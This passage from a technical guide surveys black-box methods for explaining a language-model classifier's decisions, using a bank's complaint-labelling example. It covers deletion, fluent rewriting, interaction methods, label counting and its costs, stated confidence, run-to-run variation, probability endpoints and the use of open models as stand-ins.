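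A greedy search needs fewer queries. It removes the unit whose loss lowers the score most, then repeats this with the remaining units until the label changes. For eleven words, this takes at most 66 tests. Redundancy can mislead the search, because removing the first grievance barely changes the score, and a minor word may be removed first by chance. The bank should therefore finish by putting the removed words back one at a time, leaving in each one that does not restore the old label. Every remaining deletion is then needed to change the label, although a different, smaller set may exist.

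Deletions rarely produce a sentence that a customer would write. The bank could instead ask a second language model for rewrites such as "My card was charged once and you have answered my emails", check each against the classifier, and undo any unnecessary changes. One query to the classifier is enough to confirm that a counterfactual is true, whatever its source. Which counterfactual is smallest depends on how the bank measures distance. For example, replacing one word with its opposite is a small edit if the bank counts words but a large one if it compares meanings.

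### What counts as a unit

The earlier example divided the same message into "twice" and the whole clause about the emails. Those units have Shapley values of 0.38 and 0.39, compared with 0.31 for each phrase here. The model and message are the same in both examples, so the scores differ only because of where the bank cut the message and what text remained.

Single words are the usual unit, but they split expressions whose meaning depends on the words being together. "Charged" and "twice" may each score low even though "charged twice" is a serious grievance. Whole sentences avoid this problem and need fewer queries, but this message has only one sentence, which would receive all the credit. Phrases that each make one point are a reasonable compromise for short messages. The bank should set the rule for choosing phrases before it sees any scores, since otherwise it could pick the division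 that gives the most convenient explanation.

### What counts as removing it

The bank can remove a phrase by deleting it, replacing it with a neutral placeholder, or replacing it with other text that reads naturally. Deletion is easy and repeatable but often leaves a broken sentence. A placeholder marks where the phrase was, but it may itself affect the model's decision. Natural-sounding replacement text avoids both problems, but the bank has to choose what to write.

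Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to make that choice. One replaces the missing part with values drawn without regard to the rest of the input, such as a phrase from a random other message, and averages the results. The other draws only values that are likely given the rest. The two methods agree only when the parts of the input are independent, and words in a sentence are not. A language model asked to fill the gap in "My card was ___ and nobody has answered my emails" does something close to the second, and it may well write "blocked". The original phrase, "charged twice", then looks unimportant because another complaint has replaced it.

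*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024), an early method for text generators, replaces a random 30% of the tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, a smaller language model, and measures how far the probability of the original next token falls. If the probability drops, the replaced tokens gain importance and the others lose some. This repeats until the model still ranks the original next token among its top three after the least important 70% of tokens have been replaced. Zhao and Shan found the resulting scores more faithful than those of seven other methods on six open models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The method needs token probabilities, and the number of queries isn't known in advance because it depends on when the stopping rule is met.

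LIME-LLM uses a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rewrite the input. For each variant, LIME-LLM chooses which words to keep, and Claude fills the gaps, leaving the kept words unchanged. Twenty variants are enough for one explanation. Half use *neutral* replacements, which should preserve the label, and half use *boundary* replacements, which should change it. The prompt for the boundary half forbids synonyms because Mihaila and colleagues found that Claude would otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor". LIME-LLM then fits a linear model, as LIME does, and measures each variant's closeness to the original partly by shared words and partly by meaning.

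The method was tested on BERT classifiers, which are much smaller than current language models, using 150 texts in which human annotators had marked the words that justify the label. The main measure is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Task | LIME with deletion | LIME-LLM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 0.510 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
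| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 | 0.540 |

Mihaila and colleagues present this as a gain in fidelity, but agreement with human annotators measures plausibility. The procedure also favours such agreement. To make the boundary variants, it preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and has a language model rewrite them to change the label. A word's final score therefore depends partly on a prior guess about which words matter. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model lowered the sentiment result from 0.681 to 0.578. LIME's scores of 0.336 and 0.255 are also odd because they are well below random, which points to a systematic effect rather than noise from broken sentences.

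In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested fluent replacement by filling gaps with BERT and saw no measurable improvement over deleting the text. Their main tests measured how much the model's output changed rather than whether people agreed with the scores, and BERT writes less convincing replacements than Claude does, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Still, the case for fluent rewriting remains unproven where faithfulness is the aim. A bank could try both deletion and fluent replacement on the same fifty messages and treat any phrase whose score changes sharply as unsettled.

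### Long documents and generated answers

Scoring each word separately takes many model calls when the input is a long letter, and a generated answer has no single label whose probability the bank can track. Monteiro Paes and colleagues address both problems with a framework called MExGen.

To get a number from a generated answer, it takes the answer y that the model gave to the original input and asks how likely the model would be to write the same answer after a change to the input. For an answer of L tokens the score is

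S(x) = (1/L) × Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x)

which is the average log-probability of the original tokens given the changed input x. For a one-token label this is just the log-probability of the label. When the API returns only text, MExGen compares the new answer with the original by a similarity measure instead.

To handle long inputs, it scores whole sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of units. Suppose a customer sends the bank a letter with 40 sentences and 800 words. Leave-one-out on the sentences takes 41 calls, including one for the full letter. Splitting the top ten sentences into four phrases each gives 70 units, and at five variants per unit the second round takes 350 calls, for a total of 391. Scoring every word at five variants each would take 4,000 calls.

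For the second round, MExGen offers leave-one-out and two versions of the standard methods that need fewer model queries. *C-LIME* fits a linear model to only five to ten variants per unit and removes at most two or three units at a time, whereas LIME by default uses thousands of variants regardless of the input's length. *L-SHAP* calculates Shapley-style averages but combines each unit only with its close neighbours.

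Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested these on summaries and on answers to questions about a paragraph. They removed the highest-scoring units until 20% of the tokens were gone, then measured how far the output moved from the original. A larger change meant a better ranking. All three MExGen variants beat PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that uses a similar number of queries, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B answering questions, L-SHAP scored 57.0, C-LIME 56.4, plain leave-one-out 54.9 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. Leave-one-out was close behind L-SHAP and C-LIME throughout, so the simplest method works nearly as well for many inputs.

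Those averages may hide the redundancy problem. For the larger models, the first round used leave-one-out to decide which sentences to split. If a letter states one grievance near the beginning and another near the end, and either alone is enough to produce the decision, both sentences score close to zero and the method may never split them. The second round might not correct this, because seventy units form 2,415 pairs and 350 variants that remove at most two units each will miss most of them. L-SHAP never combines units that are far apart. A company could check for redundancy inexpensively by removing all the low-scoring sentences together and seeing whether the answer changes.

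ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, explains answers based on supplied documents. It removes random sets of sentences from the documents, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear model with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The penalty is suitable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets the method work with as few as 32 variants of the documents. The developers used the resulting scores to check generated statements against their sources, cut irrelevant material from the input, and detect passages planted by an attacker. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that ContextCite needs the model's probabilities and scores only one size of unit, such as sentences.

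gSMILE works from the generated text alone. Dehghani, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, drop random words from a prompt, collect a new answer each time, and measure how far its meaning has moved from the original answer with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. They then fit a linear model that predicts this distance from the words present, giving more weight to prompts close to the original. The words with the largest coefficients are the ones that shift the answer most.

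The linear model explained much less of the variation in answers as the sample grew. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the weighted share of variance explained was about 0.7 with 32 variants for GPT, LLaMA and Claude. With 256 variants, it was 0.43, 0.24 and 0.27 respectively. The linear model did not become less accurate in absolute terms, since average errors also fell because the answers in the larger samples varied less. Dropping words from a six-word prompt gives only 64 versions, so the larger samples must have contained repeats, which limits what more variants could add. Results for one short question are weak evidence about how gSMILE would handle a customer's letter.

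Dehghani and colleagues also timed the method. With 60 variants, gSMILE took 171 seconds on GPT and LIME took 157. On Claude, they took 373 and 355 seconds. The small gap suggests that most of the time is spent waiting for the model, so the number of queries affects a company's costs far more than the statistics applied afterwards.

### Finding phrases that work together

Adding a term for the *interaction* between the two phrases removes the error in the bank's linear fit. Let s₁ and s₂ be +1 when a phrase is present and −1 when it is absent. Then

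v = 0.755 + 0.155 s₁ + 0.155 s₂ − 0.145 s₁s₂

reproduces all four probabilities exactly. The last coefficient is negative because the phrases overlap, so having both adds less than the sum of their separate effects. Its size, 0.145, is the amount by which the linear fit missed each probability, and it accounts for the 30% of the variance that the fit left unexplained.

Finding such terms in a longer text is difficult because there are so many candidates. A document with 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and the full expansion has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. In *SPEX* (2025), Kang, Butler and colleagues assume that only a few terms are large. An expansion like the one above is a Fourier transform, and signal-processing methods can recover a transform with few large terms from a small part of the data. SPEX removes units in patterns that mix the terms in a known way, then identifies the large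 terms with a decoding algorithm of the kind that corrects errors in digital transmissions.

SPEX can handle about 1,000 units, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. On long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each unit separately. It also worked on GPT-4o mini, which is available only through an API. Its main drawback is that explaining one output can take tens of thousands of queries.

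*ProxySPEX* (2025), by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, reduces this to about a tenth. It relies on a pattern in language models' behaviour, where if three units have a strong joint effect, the pairs and single units among them usually matter too. The method removes random sets of units, fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the model's answers, and identifies the interactions from the trees. Decision trees suit this structure because each branch adds a condition to the ones above it. ProxySPEX kept the 20% advantage over separate scores, but it still needs thousands of queries per explanation, which is too many for routine decisions. A company might use it on a few disputed cases or to study a recurring type of document.

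Short messages rarely need such methods. If staff divide a message into five phrases, the bank can send all 32 combinations and calculate every interaction directly. For a message with two grievances, the bank needs only the four versions it started with.

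## What can be done when the API returns text and no probabilities?

Every method that explains a decision from queries needs a decision score for each version of the message, but many of the newest models return only a label. The bank can still estimate a score by repeating the call and counting how often each label appears, or by asking the model for a number. For written answers, it can measure how much of the old answer remains in the new one.

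### Counting labels

If the bank sends the same message 100 times and gets "complaint" 92 times, it can estimate the probability of "complaint" as 0.92. This works only at a temperature of 1, where the model samples answers according to its original probabilities. At another temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). With T = 0.7, the bank's probabilities of 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.976, 0.020 and 0.004, so about 98 calls in 100 return "complaint". At a temperature of zero, nearly all calls return "complaint", so the count doesn't reveal effects too small to change the label.

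*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) classified 3,850 passages from police logs five times each, at a temperature of 0.7, to find the ones near a decision boundary. Five calls can flag a very uncertain case but can't measure much else, because five identical labels are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any probability of that label above 0.55.

To measure the effect of an edit, the bank has to compare two counts. The standard formula for the number of calls each version needs is

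n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true probabilities before and after the edit. For 95% confidence, z_{α/2} is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, z_β is 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85. Removing one of the two grievance phrases lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.90, and detecting that takes 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0900) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 calls for each version. Removing both lowers it to 0.30, which takes about six. The formula is rough for such small counts, and Fisher's exact test, which suits them better, needs eleven.

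Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. At those prices, a call that uses 300 input tokens and 400 output tokens, most of them reasoning, costs 1.84 cents.

| Fall in the probability of "complaint" | Calls for each version | Cost of comparing two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 to 0.90 | 3,200 | $118 |
| 0.92 to 0.85 | 320 | $12 |
| 0.92 to 0.80 | 130 | $4.70 |
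| 0.92 to 0.70 | 46 | $1.70 |
| 0.92 to 0.30 | 6 | $0.22 |

Running leave-one-out on all eleven words, at the precision of the table's first row, would cost about $710 for one message. The length of the reasoning affects the cost more than the length of the message does. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, measured averages of 423 and 1,422 output tokens for two small open models that reasoned before choosing a label. At 1,422 tokens, the first comparison in the table would cost $381.

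The number of calls needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so the bank can attribute only large effects cheaply. Most word scores are too small for that, but the bank can still explain this message well. To show that either grievance is enough, it has to show that the label usually holds when one phrase is missing and usually changes when both are. This doesn't require distinguishing a probability of 0.90 from 0.92. If nine calls out of ten still return "complaint" without "charged twice", the probability of that label is above 0.60 at 95% confidence. Ten calls for each of the four versions of the message cost 74 cents.

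### Asking the model for a number

The bank could instead ask the model to state its confidence along with the label, which is far cheaper than counting. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that, for the open model Qwen3-32B, this costs 1.7 times as much as asking for the label alone.

Models use very few distinct numbers when they state their confidence. Across a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) found between 1 and 13 distinct levels in 25 combinations of model and dataset. It also found that stated confidence ranked cases surprisingly well, which is useful to a bank that wants to send doubtful messages to its staff.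 An explainer has a harder task because it compares versions of a single message. If the model states 95% both before and after the bank deletes "twice", the word may have had no effect, or rounding may have hidden its effect.

Averaging several stated values helps a little. When Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged four, the five most common values made up 45% of the results instead of 92%, but the cost rose to 6.8 times that of a single label. Sun and colleagues got many more levels, up to 282, by asking ten different questions about each input and training a small model to combine the answers. Rewording the classification prompt ten times also gave more levels, but it works poorly for explanation because each rewording produces a slightly different decision, and the customer received only one of them.

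Sun and colleagues point out that a stated confidence refers to whichever label the model chose, so subtracting two confidences is misleading when an edit changes the label. Suppose the model answers "complaint, 95%" for the full message and "question, 90%" after an edit. Subtracting gives an effect of 0.05, but the confidence in "complaint" has fallen to 0.10 at most, so the effect is at least 0.85. Asking for a confidence in every label avoids this mistake.

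Even a finely graded number would be a poor decision score if it didn't follow the model's behaviour. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) defines a model's confidence in an answer as the share of its repeated answers that don't contradict it. Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, which the paper considers weak, on a measure of how closely the certainty of their wording follows that share. *MetaFaith* (2025) found the same mismatch across many models and reduced it with better prompts. But such prompts did not reliably help the seven reasoning models examined in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), and reasoning training alone brought no improvement.

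Those studies concern hedged wording more than percentages, and the evidence on percentages is mixed. On hard ten-choice exam questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the token probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the two about equally well calibrated, with stated confidence sometimes slightly better. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement, since *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measure can change which signal looks better for the same answers.

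A model's stated probability can be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, without matching how often the model gives the same answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, asked in 200 separate calls for the toss of a fair coin, gave one side about 97% of the time. When the model wrote down the probabilities instead, draws from them came within 0.02 of an even split. For an explanation of what the classifier does, counts of its repeated answers are better evidence than the probabilities it states.

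Stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two model families about the same fixed answers with equivalent prompts, and stated confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, more than twice the effect of removing one grievance. The bank should therefore fix the question's wording in advance and use stated confidence mainly for screening, then count labels for the phrases that move it most. Screening can still miss a phrase that changes the label frequency but leaves stated confidence at 95%.

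### Scoring changes in a written answer

Suppose the bank's model also drafts replies, and one contains the sentence "We have refunded the second charge." To find what led to that sentence, the bank can remove parts of the customer's letter and check whether each new reply still makes the same statement. An obvious score is the cosine similarity between the *embeddings* (vectors that represent meaning) of the old and new text.

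Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, rejected embedding similarity as the score when they adapted LIME to text-only access. They argued that an embedding compresses a whole passage into one vector and obscures the local changes that LIME's linear model is supposed to add up. They also planned to evaluate explanations by embedding similarity, which would have given an unfair advantage to a method fitted to the same measure. They instead used BERTScore, which matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and combines the results.

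The second reason concerns fair comparisons in research and doesn't matter to a bank. The first is more persuasive, but BERTScore, like embeddings, can give a high similarity score to sentences with opposite meanings. For example, "We have not refunded the second charge" has almost the same tokens as the original sentence but means the opposite. An *entailment* model, which predicts whether one text implies another, handles this better, and Rezaee and colleagues made it their main test of faithfulness. However, they discarded its "neutral" verdict and kept only the balance between entailment and contradiction. A bank should keep the neutral category because it includes replies that omit the refund.

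Their own method aims to avoid querying the model for every explanation. It first collects 20,000 prompts with the model's responses and trains a network that gives each pair an *energy*, low for real pairs and high for false ones. The false pairs combine parts of different prompts and responses, or replace the model's response with one from a person or another model. For a real pair (x, y), training minimises

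−log [ h(x, y) / ( h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′) ) ],  with h = exp(−E/τ)

where E is the energy, the sum runs over the false pairs, and τ controls how sharply the network separates them. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a given output sentence. It looks for a small selection that has low energy with that sentence and leaves a remainder with high energy. At intervals during training, the target model answers prompts cut down to the selected sentences, and those answers correct the energy network.

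After training, the method needs no further queries to produce an explanation, whereas the adapted LIME used up to 1,000 per prompt. The two methods therefore use about the same total number of queries after about 20 prompts. Rezaee and colleagues tested faithfulness on biographies that two open models wrote from lists of facts. Their score is how well the selected facts alone preserved a sentence minus how well the remaining facts did, so higher is better.

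| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, entailment | Gemma 2 9B, entailment | Llama 3.1 8B, embeddings | Gemma 2 9B, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| LIME with BERTScore | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.152 |

LIME did better in all four columns, slightly on entailment and by a wide margin on embeddings. Rezaee and colleagues attribute the wide margin to shared wording, which is plausible for biographies that repeat the listed facts. The energy-based method therefore saves queries but is somewhat less faithful. Its explanation also comes from patterns in other prompts and responses, which is a limitation in a disputed case because nobody has checked how the model reacts to changes in this customer's letter. A company could use the method to choose which sentences to remove, then query the model to confirm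 the result.

### Why identical requests give different answers

Some variation between calls comes from random sampling, but answers can also differ at a temperature of zero. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If a computer kept four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 1001.

Even with rounding, the same calculation in the same order gives the same result every time, so rounding alone doesn't explain the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an explanation from He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that a server processes requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of its sums. The bank's message may share a batch with three requests at one moment and with sixty at another. The results then differ slightly,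 which can change the chosen token when the top two have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes.

This variation is unlikely to change the label for the bank's original message, at 0.92, but it could for an edited version that gives "complaint" 0.45 and "question" 0.44. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several kinds of processor and found it negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

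The variation between runs can be large when sampling is added. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) labelled texts five times with each model and measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4 scored 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5, and GPT-4o scored 0.52 to 0.54 at 0.7. Texts in that study could have several labels, which leaves more room for disagreement than the bank's single choice among three.

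The bank needs to know how large a difference can arise when an edit does nothing. This is the *noise floor*. If single calls vary with standard deviation s and the bank averages m calls for each version, about 95% of such differences will be smaller than

1.96 × s × √(2/m)

For label counts, s is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.27 at a probability of 0.92. With 20 calls for each version, the floor is 0.17, so the count of "complaint" has to fall by at least four before the bank can attribute the drop to the edit. For stated confidence, the bank can estimate s by sending the unedited message 20 or 30 times. For written answers, it should score the answers from those repeated calls against the original answer, since they rarely match it word for word even though the input is unedited.

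A floor measured only on the unedited message can be too low. At a probability of 0.5, s rises to 0.5 and the floor for 20 calls rises to 0.31, so the bank should repeat some edited versions as well. It should also alternate edited and unedited requests, so that a busy server or an unannounced model change affects both. Testing more words raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 43% for eleven independent tests at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% by eleven corrects for this but requires more calls.

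### What always-on reasoning adds

A model that reasons before answering may write different reasoning on every call. It might focus on the double charge in one call and on the unanswered emails in another. Counting labels across repeated calls averages over these differences, whereas a log-probability at the answer token depends on the reasoning in a single call.

The customer, however, received the result of one run. Removing a phrase can make the label less likely in general without explaining why the model chose it in that run. The difference hardly matters for a message at 0.92, but for one at 0.55, before crediting any phrase, the bank should explain that the model could easily have chosen another label.

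More reasoning may make the answers somewhat more consistent, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that higher reasoning effort tended to reduce variation between runs in the GPT-5 family. But longer reasoning can use up the token limit before the model gives a label. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, one of the models Delaunay tested ran out on 39% to 48% of inputs across three tasks. In a fourth task, detecting attacks on a chatbot, 59 of the 63 inputs left without an answer were attacks. Whether an answer is missing can therefore depend on the input, so the bank should count missing answers as a separate outcome. If it dropped them, an edit that only shortened the reasoning could appear to change the label.

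### Endpoints that return probabilities directly

Some services avoid these problems with models built to make decisions. The customer sends a text and a question with a fixed set of options, and the model returns a probability for each option without generating text. TypeSafe AI's Jev introduced this format. Delaunay audited seven open models that use it, ranging from 0.4 billion to 27 billion parameters, on his own computer.

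Repeated requests returned the same probabilities, so one call for each version was enough. With probabilities, the comparison takes two calls instead of the 6,400 needed with label counts. KernelSHAP with 512 variants took between 13 and 54 seconds on the five fastest models, which is fast enough for a company to explain individual decisions on request.

The probabilities still need care. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the average gap between probability and accuracy ranged from 0.024 to 0.071. On invented medical notes it ranged from 0.073 to 0.166. The software also returned a "confidence" that turned out to be a rescaled version of the highest probability:

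confidence = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of options. For the bank's message this gives 0.88. An earlier release of the same software calculated confidence from the spread of the probabilities, which would have given 0.71. A company that used this field as its decision score could see its explanations change after a routine update, so it should use the probabilities themselves.

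Sending several questions in one request can change the answers. Adding a second question changed 15.2% of one model's multiple-choice answers and 13.7% of another's yes-or-no answers, although most models' answers barely changed. If the live system sends two questions together, the explainer has to send them together too.

Leave-one-out can still give misleading rankings when words are redundant. One note described a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Removing any single word changed this probability by less than 0.01. Leave-one-out ranked "glasses" and "arrived" among the five most important words, while LIME's top three were "droop", "slurred" and "sudden".

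Delaunay also tried KernelSHAP with log-odds, which show changes in probabilities near 1 more clearly, but found no consistent benefit on ordinary text. The linear model behind the scores fitted poorly. On yes-or-no questions about sentence pairs, it typically explained 3% of the weighted variance in the probabilities and 33% in the log-odds.

Delaunay did not test hosted services, where other customers' requests could cause batch effects that were absent on his computer. A bank that buys such a service can check for these effects by sending one message 50 times at different hours and comparing the probabilities digit by digit.

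## Can an open model be studied in place of the closed one?

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen or Llama, run it on their own computer and read every value inside it. A bank whose classifier sits behind an API could study one of these as a stand-in, in any of three ways:

- *Dissection.* The bank examines the open model's internals and assumes that the closed model works the same way.
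- *Proxy attribution.* The bank deletes words from the customer's message, records how the open model's probabilities change, and treats the resulting scores as the closed model's.
- *Imitation.* The bank trains a simple, readable model to reproduce the closed model's labels, then reads the reasons off the simple model.

All three assume that two models which give the same label do so for similar reasons.

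### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested that assumption at Meta on eleven models from four families: Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini. Most of their detailed results come from BoolQ, a benchmark in which a model reads a short passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. For each of 3,270 prompts they recorded the log-odds of "true" against "false", written ℓ. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change, Δℓ. For a stand-in S and a target T,

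prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

where r², the squared correlation, is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line function of the other's can account for. A stand-in whose log-odds were always exactly half the target's would still score 1.

Across the 55 pairs of models, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. For pairs of one open and one closed model, attribution fidelity was 0.404 for sentences and 0.130 for words. An open model's score for a word like "twice" is therefore a poor guide to the closed model's score for the same word.

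Chlenski and colleagues estimated the agreement expected by chance and the maximum that noise allows. For the chance level, they shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the models had given the same answers. The shuffled attributions still gave an r² of 0.175, nearly all of it due to the question, because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. On passage sentences alone, the chance level was 0.017 and the observed value was 0.404, so the models do agree to some extent about content. To estimate the maximum, they ran every model five times, since two models cannot agree more closely than their own repeatability allows. Even the least repeatable pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could have reached 0.913, so noise explains very little of the disagreement.

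The other three benchmarks gave lower attribution fidelity than BoolQ sentences did:

| Benchmark | Task | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | True-or-false question about a passage | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, words | Same | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two options fills a blank | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI, three rounds | Does one text imply another? | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 |
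| RACE | Four-choice reading questions | 0.791 | 0.334 |

ANLI and RACE have more than two labels, so their figures use a generalisation of r² and are not on the same scale as the others. The ANLI figures are also rough because the closed models' APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens. These often left out a label, so the researchers assumed a low value for it.

Agreement between models was even weaker for changes to the instructions. When the researchers replaced the system prompt on ANLI with ten alternatives, the shifts in two models' log-odds had an average r² of only 0.092. A bank that wants to know how a new classification prompt would affect its decisions should test the prompt on the closed model.

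### What the open model's internals add

Examining an open model's internals worked least well. Attention patterns agreed closely between open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Because attributions can be negative and attention weights cannot, Chlenski and colleagues also compared attention with the absolute size of each attribution. Attention then explained about 20% of the variation in size across all sentences, and about 10% across passage sentences after they controlled for sentence length.

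Two models can attend to the same sentence and use it differently. Open models agreed well on how far a deletion moved the model's final vector (r² of 0.843), but poorly on how closely that movement lined up with the direction that separates the two labels (0.201). Much of the agreement on distance came from the instructions, because removing them moves the final vector a long way in every model. For passage sentences alone, the r² for distance was 0.599. Distance was still the most useful internal measure for those sentences, explaining 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. It can suggest which sentences matter, but not which label they support.

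The study did not cover activation patching or sparse autoencoders. Findings from those methods may transfer better, but a bank has no reason to assume they do.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 makes it tempting to conclude that models agree on what the answer is but not on why. That overstates the result. Competent models give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low ones when it is "false", which pushes prediction fidelity up even if their finer differences in confidence are unrelated. Looking at one correct answer at a time removes that effect:

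| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In the last two rows, the models agree more on which sentences matter than on confidence. This reversal is partly due to keeping only correct answers, which confines both models' log-odds to one side of zero, and r² tends to fall when the range narrows. Chlenski and colleagues therefore present it as a diagnostic. Attribution fidelity is steadier, staying between about 0.43 and 0.56 in every row.

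Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs, the rankings by prediction fidelity and by attribution fidelity had a correlation of 0.94, so the candidate whose log-odds best track the closed model's is probably also the best source of attributions.

### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

How closely an open model matches a closed one can vary widely between prompts, which an average doesn't show. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o and ranked the BoolQ prompts by *support*, meaning how far deleting a single passage sentence could push Qwen away from its own answer. Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time in the top third of prompts and 47% of the time in the rest. In the top third, picking a sentence at random would have matched 29% of the time, and picking the one that shared the most words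 with the question would have matched 63% of the time, so word-matching accounts for a good part of the success.

The pattern held for all six closed or hosted targets, with match rates of 76% to 86% in the top third and 43% to 53% elsewhere. Those six models agreed with one another about as often as Qwen agreed with them. Some texts evidently have one decisive sentence that any competent model will find. The match rate was 57% where Qwen was most confident and 61% elsewhere, so Qwen's confidence did not identify these texts.

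Two limits matter for a bank. Qwen answered "true" on more than four-fifths of the favourable prompts, and support was a much weaker guide when it answered "false". A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a false answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences cannot reveal. The same problem would arise if the bank's model labelled a message a question because it contained no grievance.

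Qwen is also a less reliable stand-in when the target makes a mistake that Qwen does not. In those cases, the two models shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even on favourable prompts. Customers are most likely to dispute wrong decisions, so these are the decisions the bank most needs to explain.

### A cheap model with a screening step

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a much more optimistic result in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP on small models to explain large ones, and report over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made by running the same methods on the large model, at 9.5% of the cost. They use a small model as a stand-in only after it passes two checks.

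The check on the task happens once. Let q be the share of 1,000 altered copies of an input for which an explanation correctly predicts the *target's* label. For each sampled input, the method compares the stand-in's explanation with the target's own:

d = q_stand-in − 0.9 × q_own

After each new input, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the average of d. The stand-in passes if the whole interval lies above zero. It fails if the whole interval lies below zero, or if the interval still includes zero after 50 inputs. Checking after every input gives a stand-in more chances to pass by luck, so the true error rate could exceed the nominal one. In practice, though, an average of 98.9% of the passes were correct.

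The check on the individual input is simpler. If both models give the original text the same label, the method uses the stand-in's explanation. Otherwise, it generates one from the target.

| Task | GPT-4o's own LIME explanation | Explanation from Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| School exam questions | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| Short factual answers | 97.7% | 89.4% |
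| Long film reviews | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| Fake news | 84.0% | 78.3% |

The percentages are values of q for GPT-4o's behaviour. "Over 90% fidelity" refers to the ratio between the columns, so the long film reviews meet that threshold even though Qwen's explanation predicts the label only 70.9% of the time.

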